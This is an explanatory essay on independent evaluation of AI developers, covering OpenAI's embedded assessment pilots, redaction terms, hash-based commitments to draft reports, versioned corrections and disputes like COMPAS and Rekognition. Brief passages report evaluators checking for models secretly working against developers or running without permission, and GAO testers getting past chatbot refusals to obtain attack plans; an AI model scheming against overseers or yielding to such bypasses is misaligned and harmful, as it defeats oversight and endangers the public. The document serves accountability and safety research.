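In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four organizations. Transluce would examine the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Apollo Research would look for signs, in training and internal use, that models were secretly working against their developers. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI agents, would search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

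Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information." That category is very broad, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. It could tell the public about a serious flaw in one only if it also found the flaw in a released model.

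Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's summary of the publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. This limit is valuable but hard to enforce, because an embarrassing paragraph will often also contain confidential information.

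Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

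Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to company executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce does not specify who makes the final decision if the disagreement continues.

Both evaluators can tell readers how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, and it may disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its equivalent "meta-transparency" rights. These rights already matter because in December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

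Earlier in the year, METR had negotiated publication terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

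According to the public report's redaction statement, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR decided what counted as important and did not mark the other redactions, so readers cannot tell how many there were.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published this standard and checklist in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* notes that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it will report against a standard from its own network. A shared checklist is still useful because evaluators who complete it answer the same questions, so readers can compare their answers.

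AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) later applied the same idea to evaluators who work inside a company. The open letter has more than 100 signatories and appeared two months before OpenAI's announcement. Transluce's terms meet some of the letter's conditions better than others.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
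| Full editorial control | Editorial control, except for redactions and results on internal-only models |
| Openness about methods, access and terms | Transluce can publish the terms, its access requests and OpenAI's decisions |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organizations in the first phase |

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 makes evaluators look more independent than they are. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a founder leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their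 father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from softening a report to keep their access. A stricter checklist could close most of the other gaps, but this one will remain as long as developers choose their evaluators. If the evaluator logs its completed checklist before work begins, though, it cannot quietly revise its account of its interests after someone discovers a conflict.

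### Committing to a report before the developer reads it

The nonprofit in the invented case tested the chatbot from ordinary accounts, so it needed no permission to publish. Suppose the developer now gives it internal access to find out why the results of the two tests differed so much. The nonprofit writes a 212-paragraph report, and their agreement lets the developer read the draft and request redactions. Unless an earlier record of the draft exists, readers of the final report will have to trust the nonprofit about how much is missing.

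Before sending the draft, the nonprofit gives each paragraph its own random salt and calculates a hash:

```
leaf(i) = HASH(0x00 || salt(i) || paragraph(i))
```

It combines the 212 hashes into a Merkle root and logs the root with the number of paragraphs. When the developer receives the draft, it signs the same root, so neither side can later claim that the developer read a different text.

The developer then objects to some passages, and the nonprofit removes 14 paragraphs. It publishes the other 198 with their salts. It prints only the hash in place of each removed paragraph and keeps those 14 salts secret. A reader's software hashes the 198 paragraphs, puts the 14 supplied hashes in the gaps and calculates the root. If the result matches the log, the original had 212 paragraphs, the 14 missing ones were in the marked positions, and nobody has altered the rest. The salts and hashes add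 212 × 32 = 6,784 bytes to the report.

The nonprofit could log the redactions in a second entry:

```
type:          redacted report
draft:         entry 20417 (212 paragraphs)
removed:       14
trade secrets: 87-93, 120, 203   (developer's request)
attack method: 151-154           (developer's request)
privacy:       44                (evaluator's decision)
signatures:    [Example Nonprofit] [developer]
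```

Readers can learn something from the positions of the cuts alone. If seven paragraphs in a row are missing under a heading about how the filter works, readers should be cautious about any conclusion on the filter. The two signatures also show who asked for each cut. Without them, the nonprofit could delete a weak argument of its own and blame the developer, or the developer could deny having asked for any cuts.

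The first log entry has to give the number of paragraphs because the root alone doesn't reliably determine it. Suppose a report has four paragraphs and the nonprofit removes the last two. It could present the hash of the tree node that joins those two as the hash of a single paragraph, and claim that the report had only three. The calculation would still produce the right root, but the claim would contradict the log if the first entry gives the number as four.

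The secret salts stop a rival from testing guesses about the missing paragraphs, but they don't stop readers from inferring missing details from the rest of the report. For example, if the report counts 62 harmful replies and attributes 24, 19 and 11 of them to three of its four topics, the missing figure for the fourth must be 8. Someone has to check the remaining text for such clues before publication.

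A count of 14 paragraphs could mean 14 sentences or 14 pages, so the nonprofit should also log the length of each paragraph, unless the length would reveal something. Hashing each sentence separately would let the nonprofit withhold less text, but readers could more easily guess what is missing from a short gap. If the developer objects only to one figure, the nonprofit can publish a reworded paragraph, labeled as a substitute, beside the hash of the original. Readers can see that the wording changed, but they cannot check that the substitute is faithful.

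### Redactable signatures

An ordinary digital signature covers an exact file, so it becomes invalid if anyone removes a sentence. A redactable signature lets someone without the signer's secret key remove parts of a signed document and still show that the signer approved everything that remains. Cryptographers have studied such schemes since the early 2000s, and mobile driver's licenses use a simple form. The issuing authority signs salted hashes of the holder's details, so the holder can prove their age without showing their address.

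By signing the root of the hash tree built from its 212 paragraphs, the nonprofit creates a basic redactable signature. This helps when one organization writes the report and another publishes it. For example, an embedded evaluator could sign the full text and leave, and the developer could publish a shortened version months later. Readers could check the evaluator's signature on every remaining paragraph without the evaluator signing again.

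The same freedom lets anyone cut the document to suit themselves. A developer could publish only the three favorable paragraphs about its filter, with a valid signature, and leave out the 62 harmful replies. More elaborate schemes let the signer mark parts that nobody may remove, so the nonprofit could protect its main result, its statement of limitations and the list of restrictions on its access.

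Some schemes also hide that anything is missing. This is helpful for a medical record, where a gap might suggest a diagnosis the patient wants to keep private. It would be a serious defect in a report on a developer, so evaluators should choose a scheme that visibly marks every removal.

### Depositing the full report

Readers who can't see the missing paragraphs can rely on a trusted body that can, such as a university or a government institute. The nonprofit could give this body the complete report and all 212 salts. The body would calculate the root and compare it with the log. A match would show that it had received the text the developer reviewed, not a milder version prepared for the deposit. It could then read the 14 paragraphs and publish a signed opinion. It might conclude that 11 contain real secrets or attack instructions, while the other three describe a failed safety test and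 contain neither.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. The committee is well placed to make the company fix a problem, but it is a poor choice to settle a dispute over redactions because it belongs to the foundation's own board. A body that took no money from either side would be more convincing in that role.

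The nonprofit may also worry that one institution could leak the report, lose it or give in to pressure. It can reduce this risk by encrypting the report, storing copies of the encrypted file in several places and splitting the key with a method called secret sharing. To let any three of five institutions recover the key, the nonprofit picks random numbers a and b and uses them to draw a curve:

```
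f(x) = key + a·x + b·x²
```

Each institution receives one point on the curve, from f(1) to f(5). Three points determine the whole curve, including its value at zero, which is the key. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two dishonest institutions learn nothing about the key. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number. The institutions can still recover the key if two of them lose their points.

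The contract should allow the deposit from the start, because an evaluator who has promised confidentiality can't give the report to a university without the developer's consent. It should also allow the evaluator to log the root. A salted hash reveals none of the text, but a cautious lawyer may still regard the existence and length of a draft as confidential. The contract should also specify when the institutions may open the report, for example after five years or under a court order. Even without such a clause, a court might order them to produce it, and a public body might have to release its copy under a freedom-of-information request.

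### What disappears before the commitment

The log shows that 14 paragraphs are missing, but not whether the developer had good reason to object to them. The parties chose the labels in the second entry themselves, so a paragraph marked as a trade secret might describe a clever filter or a safety test that the company never ran.

Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no gap. If the nonprofit leaves out a paragraph because it expects an objection, the draft has 211 paragraphs and the root is still valid. The two sides could also agree on cuts by telephone and log the draft afterward. The developer's signature on the root shows only what the developer formally received, so it would not reveal what the developer had seen or discussed earlier.

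METR has been unusually open about pressures of this kind. It acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with AI companies affected the design of its pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Because the companies' goodwill was one of the considerations, readers can't tell how the report would have looked without it, though many careful authors would drop a weak claim for ordinary reasons. METR stands by its conclusions.

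METR's pilot let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and left, the public report could have looked the same. The evaluator could make such withdrawals visible by logging an entry at the start of each project with the company's name, the scope and the expected date of the report. But some companies might then refuse to take part, and METR had offered the silent exit to help maintain its relationships with companies.

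Earlier commitments make it harder to remove findings unnoticed. The nonprofit's plan could list the questions that the report must answer, so that readers would notice if one were omitted. Its staff could also log a hash of their working notes every evening. A trusted body that received those notes could compare them with the draft and ask why any finding was missing. These steps would not reveal what employees had been afraid to tell the evaluator, or what was in the records that the developer declined to show.

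### Erasure requests and permanent logs

A log that nobody can edit seems to conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 17 gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organization erase their personal data. Suppose a mother gives the nonprofit her son's conversations with a chatbot, and the nonprofit logs a hash of each one. If the son later asks the nonprofit to erase his data, it can delete the conversations, but it can't remove the hashes without breaking the log.

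The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair, so the nonprofit might be entitled to refuse. But building a log that works only if evaluators win every dispute over erasure would be unwise, especially when the person asking is a teenager whose worst moments are in the file.

A hash is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. Without a salt, anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number. A salt prevents that, but the nonprofit holds both the salt and the conversation, so it can still connect the hash to the son.

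The same hash might therefore be personal data for the nonprofit but not for the log operator. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for every holder, and that their status depends largely on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. Applying this ruling to audit logs is an inference, and regulators may be stricter. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board warned that hashes of personal data can still be personal data, and advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where that would conflict with data protection principles.

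In practice, the nonprofit can delete the salt along with the conversation. The log keeps a 256-bit hash, but nobody can connect it to the son, even by guessing every word he wrote. The log's inclusion and consistency proofs still work because they use only the hash. If each conversation has its own salt, the nonprofit can erase one conversation and keep the evidence for the others.

This works only if everyone who holds a copy of the salt deletes it. The developer may have one from reviewing the draft, and so may the trusted body, so the contract should require both to delete theirs on request. Published paragraphs can't be recalled, because readers have downloaded them with their salts. Evaluators should therefore settle privacy questions before publication and publish only the hash of any paragraph they are unsure about.

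Erasure also destroys evidence. Suppose a report relies on conversations from 40 families and five families later withdraw. Critics can then check the conversations of at most 35, and a suspicious developer may suggest that the rest never existed. Before the deletion, the trusted body could check the five families' conversations against the log and sign a statement, without names, that they existed and supported the finding. Critics would have to rely on that statement for the deleted conversations.

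## Publishing findings in versions, with corrections and replies

Two weeks after the nonprofit in the invented case publishes its report, a reader compares one of the tables with the released scoring sheet and finds two figures swapped. The table lists 19 harmful replies for self-harm and 24 for eating disorders, and the sheet has the reverse. The total of 62 is still right. A newspaper may already have quoted the wrong figures, and if the nonprofit corrects its web page without noting the change, anyone who checks the article against the page will think the newspaper made the mistake.

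### What each version needs

With versioned publication, the nonprofit leaves the first report online and adds a corrected one beside it. The report needs a fixed identifier that still works if the website moves. Many publishers use a DOI (digital object identifier), which they can redirect to a new address. Each version also needs a number, a date, a note of what changed, and links to its evidence, because a later version may rely on new transcripts or a revised scoring guide. The note for the reversed rows might look like this:

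```
report:         Example Nonprofit, report 7
version:        2 (April 6, 2026)
replaces:       version 1 (March 24, 2026), still online
change:         two rows reversed in the table of topics;
                self-harm is 24, eating disorders 19
found by:       a reader
effect:         total of 62 unchanged
scoring sheet:  [hash], same as version 1
transcripts:    [root], same as version 1
```

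The two matching hashes show that the nonprofit corrected the table without changing the data. The nonprofit should also log a hash of each version. To reach people who saved version 1, it could print on every page an address where readers can look up the latest version, and write to journalists it knows used the wrong figures.

If every corrected comma led to a new whole-numbered version, readers would overlook the important notes. The nonprofit could number small fixes 1.1 and 1.2 and keep whole numbers for changes to a claim, a figure or the method. It should log the small fixes too, since it alone decides which ones are small.

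### Preprint servers and journals

Scientific publishers already handle changes in several ways. Preprint servers, where authors post papers online before a journal has reviewed them, usually keep every version. Conventional journals treat the published article as final and attach notices to it. Some newer journals publish successive versions together with the reviews.

| Where | Earlier versions | How readers learn of a change | Where criticism appears |
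|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology | Stay online | A dated list of versions | Comments on the paper's page |
| Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN | Each keeps its own DOI, and another DOI leads to the newest | A list of versions | Usually elsewhere |
| Conventional journal | The publisher may replace the online text | A separate correction or retraction notice, linked to the article | Letters, if the editor accepts them |
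| *F1000Research* | Stay online | A version number in the title and a summary of changes | Signed reviews beside the paper |
| *eLife* | Stay online | A dated list of versions | Public reviews and an editors' assessment, with any reply from the authors |

Zenodo would suit a small nonprofit because it is free and accepts reports and data as well as papers. *F1000Research* and *eLife* handle disputes better, since anyone who opens the paper also finds the criticism. Conventional journals declined to publish most of COMPare's letters about misreported trials, so readers of those trials had no link to the criticism.

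The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends keeping a retracted paper online, marking it clearly, and explaining who retracted it and why. But even a clear notice often fails to reach the people who rely on the paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 722, about 5%, acknowledged the retraction.

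### Stealth corrections

Some publishers change papers without attaching a notice. In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024) defined a stealth correction as a change to a published article with no correction note or other sign of the change. They collected cases they had noticed themselves, cases reported by users on PubPeer (a website for comments on papers), and cases posted on social media by well-known investigators of scientific errors. They found 131 affected articles, published between 2005 and 2024 by a range of publishers.

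The count proves that the practice exists but doesn't show how common it is. The researchers did not draw a random sample, and they could find a change only if somebody had seen or saved the earlier text. They recommend that publishers' systems log every change publicly.

A log of hashes would let readers detect such changes without relying on luck. But many journal websites stamp the download date on each PDF, so two copies of an unchanged article can have different hashes. The publisher should therefore hash the article before adding the stamp and let readers download the unstamped copy.

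### When developers edit their own documents

Outside findings often compare a product with its developer's promises, so it matters whether those promises change. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with a system card that described it as not a frontier model. OpenAI soon replaced the card with a version without that sentence. The deletion may have corrected a poor description, but reporters had already quoted the original.

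The following week, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of voluntary safety commitments made under the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section explaining how its work matched them. Readers who saw only the new page could not have known that the list had been removed.

A change note can also be too vague or incomplete. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. In a note on the page, OpenAI described the updated text as clearer, but it was *The Intercept* that drew attention to the missing ban. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe risks, with a list of the main changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the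 list did not mention that OpenAI had weakened its requirement to test models after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Readers who rely on the list instead of comparing the two versions will miss such a change.

OpenAI does better with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It publishes dated versions and keeps the text in a public repository where anyone can compare two versions line by line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, has numbered versions and a list of changes. Developers could do the same for system cards with almost no effort.

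Until they do, outsiders have to keep copies. The Midas Project runs a tracker that records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. Either can miss a sentence that is added and removed between two visits, so an evaluator should save the relevant pages on the day of its test and ask the Internet Archive to save them too. Suppose the developer's safety page promised in March that the teen app "blocks" advice on self-harm, but the developer changed "blocks" to "reduces" in April. With a copy from March 9, the nonprofit can show which promise applied to its test.

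### The cost of correcting in public

A nonprofit may worry that critics will use every correction against it. A developer could tell a reporter that the group has "already corrected its report three times" without mentioning that two corrections were to footnotes. *The Corrections Dilemma*, an experimental study of news readers by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, gives this worry some support. It found that corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet that issued them.

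Scientists seem to fare better if they report their own mistakes. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by scientists who had a paper retracted with similar papers by other scientists. After a retraction, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but the loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Self-reported errors may be more innocent than other errors, so honesty might not explain the whole difference.

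A company accused of harming teenagers also has every reason to save the report on the day it appears, so the nonprofit should expect the company to notice a silent edit and the story to become one about concealment. A prompt correction can also reduce legal risk. In California, for example, people who sue a newspaper for libel can generally recover only their specific financial losses unless they asked for a correction and the newspaper failed to publish one. Other publishers may not have that protection, so a nonprofit should check whether it is covered.

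The nonprofit can limit the damage by stating in each note whether the main result changed, which makes the developer's line about three corrections easy to rebut. It could also number the claims in its report, so readers can see that 2 of 40 needed changes. Some unfairness will remain, because a group that publishes its mistakes can look more careless than a company that quietly edits its pages. Journalists could reduce this unfairness by asking both sides for their change histories.

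### The right of reply in government audits

Government auditors have a long-established procedure for hearing the other side. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sets out the rules in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. Auditors of federal, state and local programs use it. For performance audits, which examine how well a program works, the procedure has five steps:

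1. The auditors show a draft to the responsible officials and ask for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any fixes they plan.
2. The officials answer, preferably in writing. If they only speak to the auditors, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it.
3. The auditors weigh any objections against the evidence. They change the report if an objection is valid and well supported. If they disagree, they give their reasons in the report.
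4. They publish the officials' comments, in full or in summary, as part of the report.
5. If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors publish anyway and note that they received no comments.

The officials can't block publication, unlike AI developers in some of the prior reviews they have sought. The third step also demands more than the usual practice in journalism. Under the Yellow Book, auditors tell readers why they were not persuaded, whereas news articles often print a company's one-sentence denial without answering it.

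The procedure is weaker at preserving a record of changes. Auditors may correct a draft after hearing from officials, and readers of the final report usually can't see what changed. If auditors discover after publication that they lacked enough evidence, the Yellow Book tells them to notify the people who received the report, take it off their website and post a notice of its removal. They may later reissue it. Removal stops new readers from relying on a doubtful finding, but it prevents them from checking what the auditors originally claimed. Leaving a copy online with a warning would discourage reliance on the finding and keep the original claims available, unless the text itself is dangerous or invades someone's privacy.

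### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the agency's investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 to find out whether popular AI products would help plan an attack. The investigators used usage statistics to select the four most popular platforms as of April 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With advice from experts, they chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. They then randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D.

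Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts they consulted included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

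The investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, ABC News reported. A single success shows that a determined tester can get past a platform's safeguards, but it says little about how often. Even if an attempt had only a 5% chance of succeeding, one tester in twenty would succeed the first time. The four results together are more informative. If each attempt had the same chance of success, p, the chance of four successes would be p^4:

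```
0.47^4 = 0.05
```

A success rate below 47% would therefore make the combined result quite unlikely. That estimate applies to attempts of up to 12 hours by GAO's investigators. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the information was not new, and that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a second team to attempt the same planning without a chatbot.

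GAO gave the companies substantial space to reply. It interviewed officials from all four and printed their comments as appendices: six pages for Anthropic, three for Google, four for OpenAI and one for SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. A separate four-page section contains the companies' views and GAO's evaluation of them. According to ABC News's summary of the replies, the companies said they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

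Readers cannot connect those replies to the results, because GAO did not disclose which platform was A, B, C or D. It also redacted details to prevent misuse, though it shared its findings with companies that asked. If OpenAI has fixed a weakness, the public doesn't know whether it involved a bomb plan or a grid plan. GAO dated the report October 16 but released it on November 18, about seven months after the tests, and the companies had changed their products by then. GAO ran its tests only once on each platform, so the report has no results for the newer versions.

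GAO could have published a salted hash of the list that matched companies to letters. This would have kept the names hidden while committing GAO to reveal them accurately later. Without the salt, anyone could have hashed all 24 possible lists and found the one that matched. Once the companies had fixed the weaknesses, GAO could have published the list and the salt, and readers could have matched each reply to its result.

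### Flaw reports and incident databases

Many findings are too small for a full report. A user may find one prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data, or a newspaper may describe one accident. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for such findings, called an AI flaw report. The form records the system and its version, when the flaw appeared, what happened, which of the developer's policies it violated, and how to reproduce it. It also has a status field, which can change as the developer investigates. Longpre and colleagues want a coordination center to pass each report to every company affected, because a prompt that bypasses one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

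Such a center would need rules for disagreements, and the CVE program in software security is a good model. It gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent number. If the software's maker denies that the problem is a security flaw, the program can mark the record as disputed without ruling on who is right. If an entry turns out to be a duplicate or a mistake, the program marks it as rejected but keeps the number, so old references still lead to a record.

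Incident databases collect reports of harms that have occurred or nearly occurred. The AI Incident Database gives each event a number and groups news reports about it under that number. Editors review submissions and describe the companies involved as alleged developers or deployers. A company's public response can appear with the other reports on the incident's page, and the site keeps a history of edits to the record. These practices work reasonably well when people disagree about who caused an incident. They are less helpful when ten newspapers repeat one mistaken story, because readers may take the ten reports for independent sources.

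Advice to evaluators concentrates on what to disclose at publication. A network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance document in 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the document covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and track results. In the same network's Canadian post on what evaluators should share, ISED recommends that they state the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest.

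ISED also asks for a confidence interval with almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. By the same method, the nonprofit's 62 harmful replies in 1,000 conversations give an interval from about 4.9% to 7.9%. The interval reflects only chance variation in the sample, so it would not account for errors caused by a faulty scoring guide. If a language model did the scoring, ISED advises disclosing how much people checked its work.

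The Canadian list doesn't cover what happens after publication. Evaluators could add a version number, an address for reporting errors, and a place for the developer's reply.

### A dispute record for the invented audit

A company's reply is often too general to test. According to Engadget, Meta responded to the CNN test by saying it had taken steps "to fix the issue identified." An outsider can't tell from that reply which version to retest or from what date.

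A dispute record asks for that information claim by claim. In the invented case, the nonprofit could list its claims on a public page and let the developer answer each one. By mid-April, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Developer's reply | Retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On March 9–10, 62 of 1,000 conversations contained a harmful reply | Transcripts and scoring guide, log entry 18391 | A rerun on March 31 found 4 | Not possible: nobody preserved the March 9 version | Disputed, April 2 |
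| 2. Self-harm produced more harmful replies than any other topic | Scoring sheet | None by April 7 | Not needed | Corrected in version 2, April 6 |
| 3. The app still gives harmful replies at this rate | Same transcripts as claim 1 | Filter version 15 went live on March 19 | A university lab found 5 in 1,000 on April 14 | Out of date, April 15 |
| 4. The developer ignored a request for comment | Sent email, March 12 | It answered on March 13 and supplied the message | Not needed | Withdrawn, April 3 |

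Splitting the report into claims keeps a dispute about one from casting doubt on the others. The developer was right about claims 3 and 4, but neither affects the number of harmful replies in March. Claim 3 was wrong because the report described old results in the present tense. If the nonprofit had written only about March 9 and 10, the new filter would not have made the claim wrong.

The record needs rules about who can write each part. The nonprofit controls the claims and evidence, the developer controls its replies, and the lab signs its own retest. Neither side can edit the other's words. A claim is marked disputed as soon as the developer contests it with a specific reason, just as a CVE record can be when a software maker objects. The developer can therefore make every claim look controversial, so readers have to read the reasons as well as the labels.

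Marking a claim "corrected" or "withdrawn" should require the nonprofit's signature, because either label is an admission. "Out of date" is a judgment about a retest, so the two sides could let the lab apply that label. If they can't agree on a lab, the claim stays "disputed" and the record lists the labs each side refused.

The developer also needs a deadline for its reply. The nonprofit might allow 14 days and then enter "none by April 7," as in claim 2. It could still add a late reply with its own date. If a reply is long, the page can show a short version that the developer has approved and link to the rest. A reply that reveals a teenager's identity or explains how to get past a filter would need the same redaction process as the report.

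If every reply, retest and change of status has its own log entry, a reader can reconstruct the page as it stood on any date. A university library could host the page and keep accepting replies and retests if the nonprofit closed.

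## Disputes with developers and which objections a record can settle

In the dispute record for the invented case, the nonprofit's main claim is still marked "disputed" because nobody preserved the chatbot version the nonprofit had tested. A better record would have helped. In several real disputes, however, developers and their critics agreed on most of the evidence but disagreed about what it meant.

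### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

Some US courts use COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk", counted a new offense that led to a jail booking as reoffending, and published its data and code.

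| COMPAS rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe thought the proper test of fairness was whether a higher-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups. It roughly did, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating reoffended.

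Both calculations are correct. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict with a formula:

```
FPR = p / (1 - p) × (1 - PPV) / PPV × (1 - FNR)
```

The false positive rate (FPR), ProPublica's measure, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated higher risk. The positive predictive value (PPV), Northpointe's measure, is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk. The share of each group who reoffended, p, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. At those rates, a new tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both groups would still have an FPR of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. An imperfect tool cannot equalize all three measures unless the groups reoffend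 at the same rate.

A perfect record would not have ended this argument, because people still had to decide which kind of error mattered more. But the open data helped critics find an ordinary mistake. Matias Barenstein reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but had little effect on the false-positive rates behind ProPublica's main claim. Without the data, nobody outside ProPublica could have found the error or measured its effect.

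### Rekognition and the confidence threshold

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of them, about 5%. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

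Rekognition gives each match a confidence score, and the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that this was too low for police work and that it recommended 99%. Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, wrote that the company had compared the members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces at the 99% threshold and found no false matches. He also complained that the ACLU had not published its dataset or detailed results. The ACLU answered that it had used the setting Amazon supplied. In January 2019, an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition told Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold.

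The scores of the 28 false matches would have settled part of this dispute, because anyone could have counted how many were above 99%. If none were, Amazon was right that its recommended setting would have prevented them. Amazon's rerun could not show this, because it changed the database as well as the threshold. Amazon's larger database offered more chances for a false match, but its photos may have been easier to tell apart than mugshots.

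Even with the scores, the two sides could have disagreed about whether to judge a product at its default setting, the recommended one or the one customers use. An evaluator can avoid much of that argument by reporting results for all three. Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more genuine matches, so some police forces may prefer a lower threshold than Amazon recommends.

### Copied articles and manipulated prompts

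When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, it filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in a January 2024 blog post that the newspaper seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by pasting in long excerpts. In February, OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. The *Times* denied hacking and said it had prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles to look for evidence of copying.

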